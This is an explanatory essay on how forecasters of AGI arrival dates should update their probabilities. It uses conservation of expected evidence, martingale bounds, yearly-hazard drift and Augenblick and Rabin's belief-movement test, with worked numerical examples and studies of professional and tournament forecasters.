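A forecaster should write down her likelihood ratios before she sees the results. Otherwise, she can choose whichever reading suits her each time. In the earlier example, a high score favours the short hypothesis by 1.1 to 1 on the bullish reading, and a low score favours it by 0.50 / 0.45, or 1.11 to 1, on the bearish reading. By switching readings, she could count any 50 scores as at least 117 to 1 for short timelines, and a sceptic could count the same scores as at least 117 to 1 against.

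She also needs results that are more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose researchers study firms that have reorganised around AI, then return two years later to see whether its effect on output has doubled. Say the chance of doubling is 75% if the bullish reading is right and 15% if the bearish one is, whether AGI is near or far. If the effect doubles, the ratio between the readings is 5, and a forecaster who was 80% sure of the bullish reading becomes 95% sure. The limit on how much benchmark scores can multiply her odds of AGI by 2035 rises from 4 to 20. If she had already seen enough high scores to put AGI by 2035 at 80%, this one study would take her to 95%, which no number of further scores could have done. If the effect doesn't double, the limit falls to about 1.2, and her probability of AGI by 2035 drops to 54%.

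The dispute over compute could have provided such a test. In 2018, each side could have written down how much it expected AI to improve over the next three years if the largest training runs hardly grew. People who thought progress depended almost entirely on compute would have predicted a stall, while people who expected better algorithms would have predicted continued progress.

Good tests of this kind are hard to find, as the two camps at the July 2025 workshop discovered. In the discussion below *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, the post's author says that looking for conflicting predictions keeps an argument tied to reality but can draw people towards whatever is easiest to check. The alternative, examining why the two sides interpret existing data differently, can reach harder questions but can also become too introspective. According to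 the post, people often disagree even about how to describe what has already happened in AI, so a short account that every side accepted would be progress.

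## What does conservation of expected evidence demand of timeline updates?

A forecaster who writes down her likelihood ratios in advance can also check whether they are consistent. Conservation of expected evidence requires her current credence to equal the average of the credences she might hold after the next result, weighted by the probability of each result. If some possible news would shorten her timeline, other possible news must therefore lengthen it by enough to keep that average equal to her current credence.

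The proof takes two lines. Let H be the short hypothesis and E any result that may or may not happen:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The first line is true because E either happens or doesn't. The second line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. The proof assumes nothing about AI, so it applies to forecasters whatever their views on AI. The LessWrong wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also calls the rule the law of total expectation.

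Suppose she is at 50% and thinks the next flagship model has an 80% chance of being on trend. If it is, she will go to 53%. These numbers are invented, but once she has chosen them, she can no longer choose her credence after a below-trend model:

0.50 = 0.80 × 0.53 + 0.20 × x, so x = 0.38

If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by some date at 50%, and sees an 80% chance that the next model will raise her estimate to 53%, then a disappointing model should lower it to 38%. The 80% chance of gaining 3 points then balances the 20% chance of losing 12. If she thinks a disappointing model would lower her estimate only to 47%, at least one of her other numbers is wrong. The average of 53% and 47%, weighted by their probabilities, is 51.8%, so that should already be her estimate.

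The same rule applies to every later result, so a rational credence must be a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value. By January 2036, her credence will be 0% or 100%. If it is 50% now, she must consider those two outcomes equally likely, however her credence moves in the meantime.

### Expected results still count

A result can be a reason to update even if the forecaster expected it, though people sometimes say otherwise. The forecaster in the example gave an on-trend model an 80% chance, and now she knows that it happened. Her estimate moves by 3 points because the 20% chance that it wouldn't happen has been ruled out.

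The more strongly a forecaster expected a result, the less it can change her credence in a hypothesis. Her credence in hypothesis H after seeing result E can't exceed P(H) / P(E), since H and E together can't be more probable than H alone. If she starts at 50%, a result she thought 80% likely can raise her credence to at most 62.5%, and one she thought 95% likely to at most 52.6%. She reaches these maximums only if her credence would have fallen to zero had the result not occurred.

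A new model that beats the last one doesn't have to shorten a consistent forecaster's timeline. It would have to if the only alternative were a model that fails to improve, but forecasters usually distinguish more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a model well above trend, which would raise her estimate to 62%, and a 20% chance to one below trend, which would lower it to 41%. An on-trend model, which has the remaining 65% chance, beats its predecessor by only as much as she had assumed and leaves her still at exactly 50%.

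A forecaster can't expect every outcome to shorten her timeline. If one outcome would raise her credence that AGI is close, the other must lower it. In 1631, the priest Friedrich Spee described witch trials that treated fear as proof of guilt and calm as proof too, because witches pretend to be innocent. A forecaster reasons the same way if she takes a strong model as a sign that AGI is close and a weak one as a sign that laboratories are hiding their best systems.

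*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* stresses that the balance is between making an observation and not making it, so the alternative to good news is often no news rather than an announcement of bad news. Suppose a striking AI announcement comes in 30% of weeks and raises a forecaster's credence in short timelines by 2 points. Each week without one must then lower it by about 0.9 points. This downward update is easy to forget because no announcement prompts it. A forecaster who updates only on the announcements will drift towards short timelines even if the news is exactly what she expected.

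The rule also applies when a forecaster chooses what to read. Given a choice between a new METR measurement and a new adoption survey, she may expect one to change her forecast more, but she can't expect either to move it in a particular direction on average unless she is planning to misread it.

### May you know which way you will move?

The wiki entry states the rule correctly, including that a likely small move in one direction must balance an unlikely large move in the other. It adds that anyone who can anticipate moving in a particular direction "should just go ahead and update now". That is good advice for someone who expects to move up on average, but bad advice for someone who merely thinks a move up is more likely than a move down.

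*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists this confusion first. Its example is a person who mostly believes a universal law. She could see a counterexample at any moment, and it would destroy her belief. Each time she doesn't see one, her belief has to rise slightly. If she is 95% sure of the law, she should be at least 95% sure that her next update will be upward, but she still has no reason to make that update early.

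Yudkowsky has complained on Facebook about people who update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He thinks a slightly better Bayesian would jump years ahead of them and could then spend her life on a "random epistemic walk". The remark included a jibe at Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, and readers disagree about whether he meant forecasting in general or only AI timelines. Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, replied that conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average of a forecaster's possible future credences, not the rest of their distribution. If that distribution is skewed, so that small moves one way are likely and large moves the other way are rare, an observer can usually guess the direction of the next move even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong.

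Lewis is right about the mathematics. A walk with equally likely steps up and down is only one kind of martingale. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI will arrive by 2035 if each of the next three generations of models is on trend, and not otherwise. Each generation has an 80% chance of being on trend, independent of the others, so her estimate starts at 51%. It rises to 64% after one success, 80% after two and 100% after three, while a single failure takes it to zero. Each step has an 80% chance of being upward. If she jumped straight to 100% because she expected the successes to continue, she would be ignoring a 49% chance that at least one generation is not on trend.

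Lewis also claims more broadly that a person's current credence usually makes her future updates more likely to go in one direction than the other. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. A forecaster who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him. In Lewis's example, good news raises her credence to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%, so her expected credence stays at 60% if good news has a two-thirds chance.

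This tilt is much smaller for weak AI results. In the running example, a high score has a 60% chance under the short hypothesis and a 50% chance under the long one. A forecaster with 50% credence in short timelines therefore gives a high score a 55% chance, and one with 90% credence gives it a 59% chance. So even someone nearly certain of short timelines can hardly predict which way the next such score will move her. If she moves in the same direction month after month, her high starting credence doesn't explain it, so either the evidence itself is skewed, as with the three generations, or something has gone wrong.

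Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of his point in an essay on AGI timelines based on comparisons with biology. He describes learning more about a subject and realising he should have foreseen that "almost any specific fact" would move him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* shows that this reasoning applies conservation of expected evidence rather than violating it. If nearly everything a person might learn would raise her credence in H, her present credence is too low, and she should raise it before learning any of it.

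A comment below that post points out that the word "nearly" needs care, because rare facts that move a forecaster much further the other way can restore the balance. She can test this. If 95% of the results she can imagine would raise her credence by 2 points, the other 5% must lower it by 38 points on average. If she is at 50%, those results would take her to about 12%. If she can name some, she may keep her current credence. If she can't, she should follow Yudkowsky's advice and raise it now. Another comment gives the planning fallacy as an everyday case. People schedule a project as if nothing will go wrong, although they would agree that something probably will, and then push back the date with each new setback. Someone who expects a problem nobody has yet identified to delay AGI should likewise include that delay in her timeline now.

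Lewis shows that a crowd can keep moving towards a forecaster who is less accurate than it is. Suppose a crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. A forecaster who said 99% every time will have seen the crowd move towards her on nine questions out of ten. But her average squared error is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the crowd, because her one miss raises her error relative to the crowd's by more than her nine successes lower it. People who moved early to very short timelines may have been wise, but while the question about 2035 is open, later moves by others in the same direction are poor evidence that they were.

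### What a year without AGI does to a forecast

The most common source of skew is a deadline. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived before, and that this adds up to 50% over the nine years from 2027 to 2035. The yearly chance is then 7.4%, because 0.926⁹ is about 0.5. If 2027 passes without AGI, eight years are left, and the credence is

1 − 0.926⁸ ≈ 46%

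If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to 46%. At the start of the year, she saw a 7.4% chance that AGI would arrive that year, raising her probability to 100%, and a 92.6% chance that it wouldn't, lowering it to 46%. These average to 50%, where she started. Her median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, moves from the end of 2035 to the end of 2036, because the yearly chance hasn't changed and the median is still nine years away.

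| End of year, with no AGI so far | Chance in 2026 of getting there without AGI | Credence in AGI by the end of 2035 | Median date (end of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 50% | 2035 |
| 2027 | 93% | 46% | 2036 |
| 2029 | 79% | 37% | 2038 |
| 2031 | 68% | 27% | 2040 |
| 2033 | 58% | 14% | 2042 |
| 2035 | 50% | 0% | 2044 |

She has an even chance of lowering her forecast nine years in a row. A critic looking back might accuse her of missing an obvious trend, or mock her for always putting AGI nine years away. Neither criticism would be fair if the yearly chance was constant and nothing else about AI had changed.

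Few people think the chance is constant, and the effect depends a great deal on how they spread it over the years. If a is the probability of AGI in the coming year and p is the credence in AGI by the deadline, a year without AGI leaves

new credence = (p − a) / (1 − a)

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and a 2% chance of arriving in the coming year, should drop to 49% if that year passes without it. If she also gives 2036 a chance of about 5%, her median slips by two or three months rather than a full year. Had she given the coming year 15%, she would drop to 41%. So a year without AGI should most change the forecasts of people who thought it was about to arrive. The drop is larger for forecasters who are uncertain about the yearly chance, because a year without AGI is also slight evidence that the chance is low.

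A drop from 50% to 46% is what a likelihood ratio of 0.85 would produce, so favourable news during the year with a combined ratio of 1.17 would offset it. Under a constant yearly chance, a forecaster who says 50% in 2026 and again in 2027 has in effect counted a year of mildly good results, though she may appear to have ignored them.

The drift can also go the other way. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a person who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody finds a way to make it safe, and that a solution could come at any time. Each month without a solution slightly raises her probability of catastrophe, while a proven solution would make it collapse. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI will arrive by 2035 unless it meets a serious obstacle, such as a chip shortage or a government ban, gradually becomes more confident as long as no obstacle appears.

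A forecaster can even expect to become more confident in something that is probably false. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about existential risk from AI, uses Katja Grace's example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. The missing sign doesn't justify a larger rise, such as a jump to 50%, because the passengers already expected that it would probably be missing.

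### How far can a credence be expected to rise?

The rule also limits the probability a forecaster can assign to a large rise in her own credence. If her credence is p, the chance that it will ever reach x times p is at most 1/x. To see why, let q be that chance, and suppose she stops updating the first time her credence reaches xp. With probability q she stops there, and otherwise her credence ends at or above zero. Her average final credence is therefore at least q × xp. The rule requires that average to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x.

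A sceptic who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance must therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. The bound also applies to the hypothesis that AGI will not arrive by 2035. An enthusiast who is at 90% for AGI by 2035 gives that hypothesis 10%, so she must give herself at most a 20% chance of ever falling to 50%.

The bound also limits how likely a credence is to swing back and forth. Someone whose credence is 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is less than 0.5%. Someone who expects to waver between the two figures all year, depending on what they last read, therefore doesn't have a rational credence.

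Carlsmith uses the bound to criticize people who state a low probability that they don't really expect to keep. He is writing about catastrophe from AI, but the method also applies to timelines. He imagines a person who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would be "scary smart". The person would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't, so their present estimate should be 42%. Someone who answers from the gut may well say 10%, and will later be alarmed by something they had predicted.

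Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a report on AI risk, he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the AI systems that might cause it would exist by then. These estimates imply that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

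The same exercise works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster puts AGI by 2035 at 20%, and gives a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 models will reliably complete software projects that take a person a month. She imagines reading that news and expects she would raise her AGI estimate to 45%. These numbers are inconsistent, since 0.70 × 0.45 is 31.5%, which exceeds 20% even if the opposite news would take her to zero. She has to raise the 20%, lower the 70%, or decide that moving to 45% would be an overreaction.

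The last option matters because a person shouldn't defer to a future self who will be reasoning badly. In Carlsmith's example, a man with a fear of flying knows that his estimate of the risk of a crash will shoot up when he is on the plane, but this gives him no reason to raise it beforehand. Philosophers discuss such cases under the Reflection Principle, which is roughly the rule that people should believe now what they expect to believe later. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the future self as an advisor to whom one defers completely, and amends the principle for cases where information gets lost. A forecaster who expects to be swept up in the excitement of a launch, or to have forgotten by 2028 why she doubted benchmarks, should discount her imagined 45%.

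Conservation of expected evidence limits what a forecaster may expect to believe later, but it doesn't give her a reason to stay near an old estimate. A sceptic who realises that his 1% was careless should move to the right figure at once, even if he would once have thought such a change very unlikely. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty slow people down far more than respect for their earlier calculations does.

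### When is a run of updates a warning sign?

Since runs can be rational, a forecaster needs to use her own probabilities to work out how surprising a particular run is. In the flagship example, she initially gives each model an 80% chance of being on trend. If the models are conditionally independent, a run of ten on-trend models has about a one in eight chance. It would move her from 50% to 77% without a single step down, and she would have little reason to worry. Ten high scores in a row in the running example have only about a one in 285 chance, so that run should make her doubt her probabilities.

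If she is making a mistake, it may be that she updates too slowly. Suppose a piece of news should take her from 50% to 70%, but out of caution she closes only a quarter of the remaining gap each month. Her forecasts go 55%, 59%, 62%, 64%. Nothing new happens after the first month, yet anyone can predict the direction and size of her next move, so she is breaking the rule. People who say "just update all the way" have this case in mind. It also fits someone who said that one particular obstacle stood between current systems and AGI, then moved her forecast only a few points when that obstacle was overcome.

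But the same steady rise in confidence can also come from updating too far. In the discussion below *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a commenter describes hearing one person after another announce a new belief without hearing the evidence behind it. If those beliefs all rest on the same few facts and the listener treats them as independent, she is double counting and should lower her confidence. Raising it to where the trend seems to be heading would make the error worse.

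She can't tell these cases apart from the shape of the curve, so she has to list the evidence behind her last six updates. If it is one old fact that she has been absorbing gradually, she should make the rest of the update now. If it is six reports of the same METR measurement, she should count the measurement once and recompute. If it is six separate results, or just the passing of time, she may have nothing to correct.

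Lewis also suggests checking a forecaster's track record to see whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, at every stage from a question's opening to its resolution. Sluggish forecasters tend to start with reasonable forecasts and then become increasingly underconfident, because their probabilities don't keep up with the evidence. The check requires many resolved questions, and AGI by 2035 is only one question, so a forecaster would have to run it on her shorter-term AI forecasts and assume that she has the same habits with both. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often err the other way, by being overconfident and overreacting to the latest news.

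### Erring in the same direction for decades

Forecasters can also make a long run of errors without being sluggish or double counting. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Between 1981 and 2019, forecasts made a year ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points on average. As rates fell in the mid-1980s, the early 1990s and the early 2000s, forecasters kept expecting them to start rising. Economists have often taken such patterns as proof of irrationality, which is hard to believe of people who watch the data for a living.

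Farmer and colleagues asked what a perfect Bayesian would have done. Their imaginary forecaster knows that the interest rate is the sum of two parts:

rate = lasting part + temporary part

Shocks to the lasting part never fade, and shocks to the temporary part fade at a constant rate. The forecaster doesn't know how quickly the temporary shocks fade or what share of the shocks is lasting, and has to learn both from the data. In 1951, the forecaster believes the lasting share is probably small, around 9%, and that temporary shocks lose half their effect in about eight months. That was a sensible view at the time, because yields on British government bonds had never risen above 6% since 1727 and most swings had soon reversed.

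Rates then rose for three decades and fell for nearly four. The Bayesian forecaster updated correctly every year but still made much the same mistakes as the professionals. For example, its year-ahead forecasts were too high by half a point on average.

To find out why, Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories, each almost 70 years long, with known true values. Forecasters who began by underestimating how long shocks last made errors that tended to repeat, and they still hadn't learned the true values by the end. Those who began by overestimating it made errors that tended to reverse, while those whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth showed almost no pattern. Learning is slow because a single quarter contains very little information about the long run, and because it is hard to tell whether a persistent movement reflects a larger lasting share or temporary shocks that fade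 more slowly.

This doesn't contradict the martingale property. The rule averages over all the histories the forecaster considers possible, weighted by her own probabilities, and only one of them happens. In a history where shocks last longer than she first thought, her errors go mostly one way. But at every point she expects her future errors to have no pattern, and her current beliefs already take her past errors into account. Only someone who knew the outcome in advance could have done better by betting against her.

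The study is a limited defence of real forecasters. Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced the forecasters' errors, then argued that those beliefs were reasonable. This shows that rational people could have made these errors, but not that the professionals were rational. Learning is also much faster when a quantity fluctuates around a stable level or repeats a regular cycle.

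AI progress looks more like the slow case, because forecasters are trying to tell a lasting change in the trend from a temporary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees growth speed up, as METR's time horizons did in 2024, and gives a 20% chance that the faster pace will last. Each further year of fast growth has a 90% chance if the change is lasting and a 50% chance if it is temporary. If the next four years are all fast, her credence in a lasting change rises from 20% to 31%, 45%, 59% and 72%. She will have shortened her timeline every year because growth was faster each year than she had forecast.

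That run had an 18% chance by her own initial numbers, so it is little reason to fault her. A critic who says after four years that she should have seen it coming is relying on knowledge she didn't have. But the same four credences could have come from someone who was sure of the change after the first year and took three more to admit it. We can tell these two cases apart only if the forecaster wrote down her 90% and 50% at the start.

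## How much should a well-calibrated forecast move in a week or a year?

Most forecasters publish their credences without the likelihood ratios behind them, but an outsider can still check whether those credences move by a sensible amount. A consistent forecaster's credence is a martingale, meaning that she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. But she should expect it to change, by an amount that depends on how uncertain she is.

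*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines two quantities for a series of credences. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 60% and then to 55% has a movement of 0.10² + 0.05², or 0.0125. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

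Their example is a person who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and tracks her credence that both will be heads.

| First and second coin | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

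The proof needs only one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecaster's credence is p, the first bracket on the right is a fixed number, and the second averages zero because her credence is a martingale. The difference therefore averages zero at each step and over any number of steps. If the question eventually resolves, her uncertainty ends at zero, so her total expected movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p), whatever kind of evidence she expects to see.

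The result depends on squaring the changes. Twenty-five changes of ten percentage points and 2,500 changes of one point both give a movement of 0.25, although the second set adds up to ten times as much change. Without squaring, a perfectly rational forecaster's changes could add up to any total if each one were small enough.

### A budget for the question about 2035

The forecaster in the running example starts at 50% on AGI by the end of 2035, so she has a budget of 0.25. The nine years from 2027 to 2035 contain about 470 weeks. If she expects to learn at an even rate, her typical weekly change is

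√(0.25 / 470) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. This is a root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change, so a few big weeks raise it more than many quiet weeks lower it. The table gives the same figure for other starting credences and longer periods.

| Starting credence | Budget | Typical change per week | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.3 points | 4.8 points | 16.7 points |
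| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

From 50%, a move of 2.3 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for the whole week's news. One independent high or low result a week, as in the running example, would use the budget almost five times as fast at first. Updating that fast isn't irrational, but it would mean she expects to be fairly sure of the answer within about three years. If she thinks the question will stay open into the 2030s, she must believe a typical week brings less evidence than one such result.

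The budget is an average over everything that might happen, so a single forecaster's total movement can be much larger or smaller. A jump from 50% to 100% has a movement of 0.25, while a climb from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points has a movement of 0.025. Reversals make the total large. The final change also counts, so if AGI arrives when her forecast is at 70%, the last step of 30 points adds 0.09.

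Updating less often doesn't reduce the total movement she should expect. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the equality still holds if an observer sees only some of the credences, such as every second one. A forecaster who revises once a year should therefore expect nine changes with a root-mean-square size of 16.7 points. Someone who has moved by a point or two a year for several years can be consistent only if she expected most of the evidence to come later or in a form that was unlikely to appear.

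A weekly record also picks up a lot of noise. If each stated credence contains a random error, the errors add twice their variance to the expected movement of each step. Suppose the forecaster's weekly figure varies by about two points depending on her mood or what she read last. That adds 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, to each week's movement, more than the 0.0005 she expects from actual news. Between two entries a year apart, the same error adds only 0.0008 to the 0.028 she expects from news. Comparing yearly entries is therefore a much better check on her than comparing weekly ones.

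### Should she move by a point in most weeks?

Thomas Kwa made a similar calculation about the probability that AI destroys humanity in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. He imagined a credence that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 (50²) steps on average, or four to five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. He expected fewer in practice, because some events bring much more evidence than others, but he still thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

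A commenter named Lawrence objected that the average number of steps can mislead. A credence that starts at 1% takes 99 steps on average, yet it has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step. Starting from 50%, the spread is less extreme, but about one walk in twenty still ends within 500 steps and another one in twenty takes more than 6,500. The size of the steps matters even more, since a credence that starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time takes only 25 steps on average.

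Lawrence's more serious objection was that evidence might not arrive until the question is settled. He imagined someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who learns nothing until it happens or the ten years run out. Her credence falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. It moves by more than a point only in the week catastrophe strikes, and there is a 50% chance that no such week comes.

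The constant yearly chance of AGI discussed earlier has the same structure. With no other evidence, the forecaster's 50% estimate falls by 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points a week. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, her total movement is almost zero, and if it does, nearly all her movement comes in one jump. Her average movement across both cases is still 0.25.

Other commenters thought the evidence would come in bursts, for example when OpenAI releases a model. One reply was that a release produces evidence for months, first through benchmark scores, then through people's experience of using the model, and then through tools that get more out of it. Kwa compared AI news with the stock market, where weekly moves of 1% are common and moves of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade. Occasional large jumps don't change his conclusion much. Suppose 12 or 13 jumps of ten points use up half of the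 0.25 for the 2035 question. The other half, spread over 470 weeks, still gives a typical weekly change of 1.6 points. If those weekly changes follow a normal distribution, the forecast would still move by at least a point in just over half of the weeks.

Kwa and Lawrence ended up agreeing on most of this. Some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They thought Lawrence's model, in which no evidence arrives before the end, almost never fits a sufficiently smart forecaster. Kwa believed that people can reasonably make many small updates about AI. Lawrence was unsure that most people should, though he found it plausible for someone who learns many new things about AI each week. Neither recommended aiming for one-point changes, because a forecaster who does so will fixate on individual news stories. The 2.3 points are also a poor target, and are useful mainly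 for noticing when a forecaster's habits are inconsistent with her beliefs about future evidence.

One person in the discussion applied this argument to their own probability of doom, which had been moving by five points every one to three weeks. A forecast that starts at 50% should move that much about 100 times in ten years, or less than once a month, so they concluded that they were updating too much.

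### How much movement proves that something is wrong?

For a consistent Bayesian who starts at 50%, movement is never negative and averages 0.25, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 5. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. So if a single forecaster's movement exceeds 5, we can reject the hypothesis that she is a consistent Bayesian at the usual 5% significance level. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by also using a limit on how much movement can vary, and to 2.065 with a more complicated proof. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

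Even 1.31 is a high cutoff. A forecaster would need 132 changes of ten percentage points, or 15 changes of 30 points, to exceed it. The cutoffs are high because they have to hold for every possible pattern of evidence. In one ordinary case, with many independent signals that are each right three-quarters of the time, only 5% of rational forecasters would exceed about 0.65.

No similar cutoff exists for too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day there is a tiny chance that he does. If an observer starts with 50% credence that he will win and he never makes a gaffe, that credence rises slowly to 100% with almost no movement. This happens half the time. A forecaster whose credence falls slowly to zero as 2035 approaches without AGI could be equally rational. A smooth curve doesn't show that she is stubborn, so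 critics who call her that need to show which evidence she ignored.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a forecaster is right. She could pass while consistently ignoring a certain kind of news, or while reasoning correctly from a bad model of AI. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and fail the test badly. Suppose that each week she forgets all earlier results and updates from 50% on the latest one, which puts her at 55% after a high score and 44% after a low one. If her likelihoods are right, both figures are perfectly calibrated. But she would switch between them in about half of all weeks, and by 2035 her movement would be about 2.4, almost ten times her budget.

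Pooling many questions gives an observer a better test, because the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction should then average out to zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3 before they trust the comparison. That would take about twelve resolved questions that each started at 50%, so nobody can apply this version of the test to the single question of whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

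They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Random errors in reporting could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a credence of 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a personal habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

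Prices on Betfair, a large British betting exchange, came much closer to the ideal, perhaps because markets average out the overreactions of individuals. Across more than 286,000 sporting events, they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after the researchers excluded very small trades. But these averages hide offsetting errors, since prices moved too much early in a game and too little late in it.

### Why median arrival years are hard to judge

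Many people state their timeline as a year, but changes in that year aren't enough to show whether they are updating rationally. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however wild, there is some pattern of evidence that would almost certainly lead a rational person to hold them. Someone who moves from 2045 to 2038 and back to 2043 may therefore look erratic but be rational.

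Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, the expected value is a probability, and such a series would be extremely rare. If the quantity could be ten billion or minus ten billion, the series could be normal. At each step, a tiny chance of a huge move in the other direction balances the near-certain move of 0.98, and in this series the huge move never happens.

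The total movement a forecaster should expect in her mean arrival year, measured as the sum of squared changes, equals the variance of her distribution, which she has to report separately. Suppose her mean is 2045. If her standard deviation is 5 years, the total is 25 squared years, equivalent to a single five-year change. If it is 20 years, the total is 400, equivalent to sixteen such changes. The same changes could therefore be far too large for a forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 years but modest for one with a standard deviation of 20.

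Capping the possible arrival dates limits a forecast's movement only a little. If a forecaster counts every arrival after 2100 as 2100 and her expected year is 2050, the squared changes in her expected year can add up to at most 50 × 24, or 1,200 squared years, on average. That allows twelve changes of ten years each.

Forecasters usually report medians, which avoid the problem that the expected year is infinite or undefined for anyone who thinks AGI may never come. But medians are even harder to test, because they aren't martingales. In the example with a constant yearly chance, the median moves one year later in each year without AGI, but about eight and a half years earlier if AGI arrives. Weighting these two shifts by their probabilities, the forecaster should expect her median to move three or four months later each year, even though her reasoning is sound.

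How far a forecaster's median moves also depends on how thinly she has spread her probability around it. Suppose a mildly disappointing result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89, lowers two forecasters' probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 50% to 47%. The first had put 10% on each of the years around 2035, so her median moves three or four months later. The second had put only 1% on each year, so hers moves about three years later. The second will seem to have overreacted, even though both updated equally on the same news.

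The probability of AGI by a fixed date doesn't have this problem, since it lies between 0 and 1 and determines its own variance. A median tells an outsider only one such probability, the 50% chance of AGI by the median year, and only at the time of the forecast. If a forecaster's median is 2035 this year and 2032 next year, an outsider knows that her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 has risen above 50%, but it could be 52% or 80%.

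Forecasters who want others to be able to check their forecasts should therefore keep reporting the same few probabilities, for example for AGI by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050. The dates and the definition of AGI have to stay fixed, because changing either one changes the claim. "AGI within ten years" is a different claim each January, so the limit on how much a calibrated forecast should be expected to move doesn't apply to its changes over time. A nearer date also gives an earlier test, since all the expected movement in a forecast for 2030 has to happen by the end of that year.

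### Do small, frequent updates make better forecasts?

Many forecasting tournaments collect the fixed-date probabilities that this requires. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who answered 481 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. It measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. It scored accuracy by squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

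The average forecaster made one initial forecast and one update per question, and the average update was 20 points. The study's model gave such a person a score of 0.36, where lower is better. An otherwise similar person would score 0.33 if their updates averaged 10 points and 0.39 if they averaged 31. Frequent updaters also did better. People who updated often and in small steps scored 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, rare changes.

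Forecasters who moved in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. The small steps themselves don't seem to have made them accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each update 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse, while making updates 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%. Frequent updaters began no better than other people but finished ahead, and they followed more links to news stories. Researchers also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants about an hour of training, which covered base rates and how to combine sources. The training made their updates 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate, though it included no advice to take small steps.

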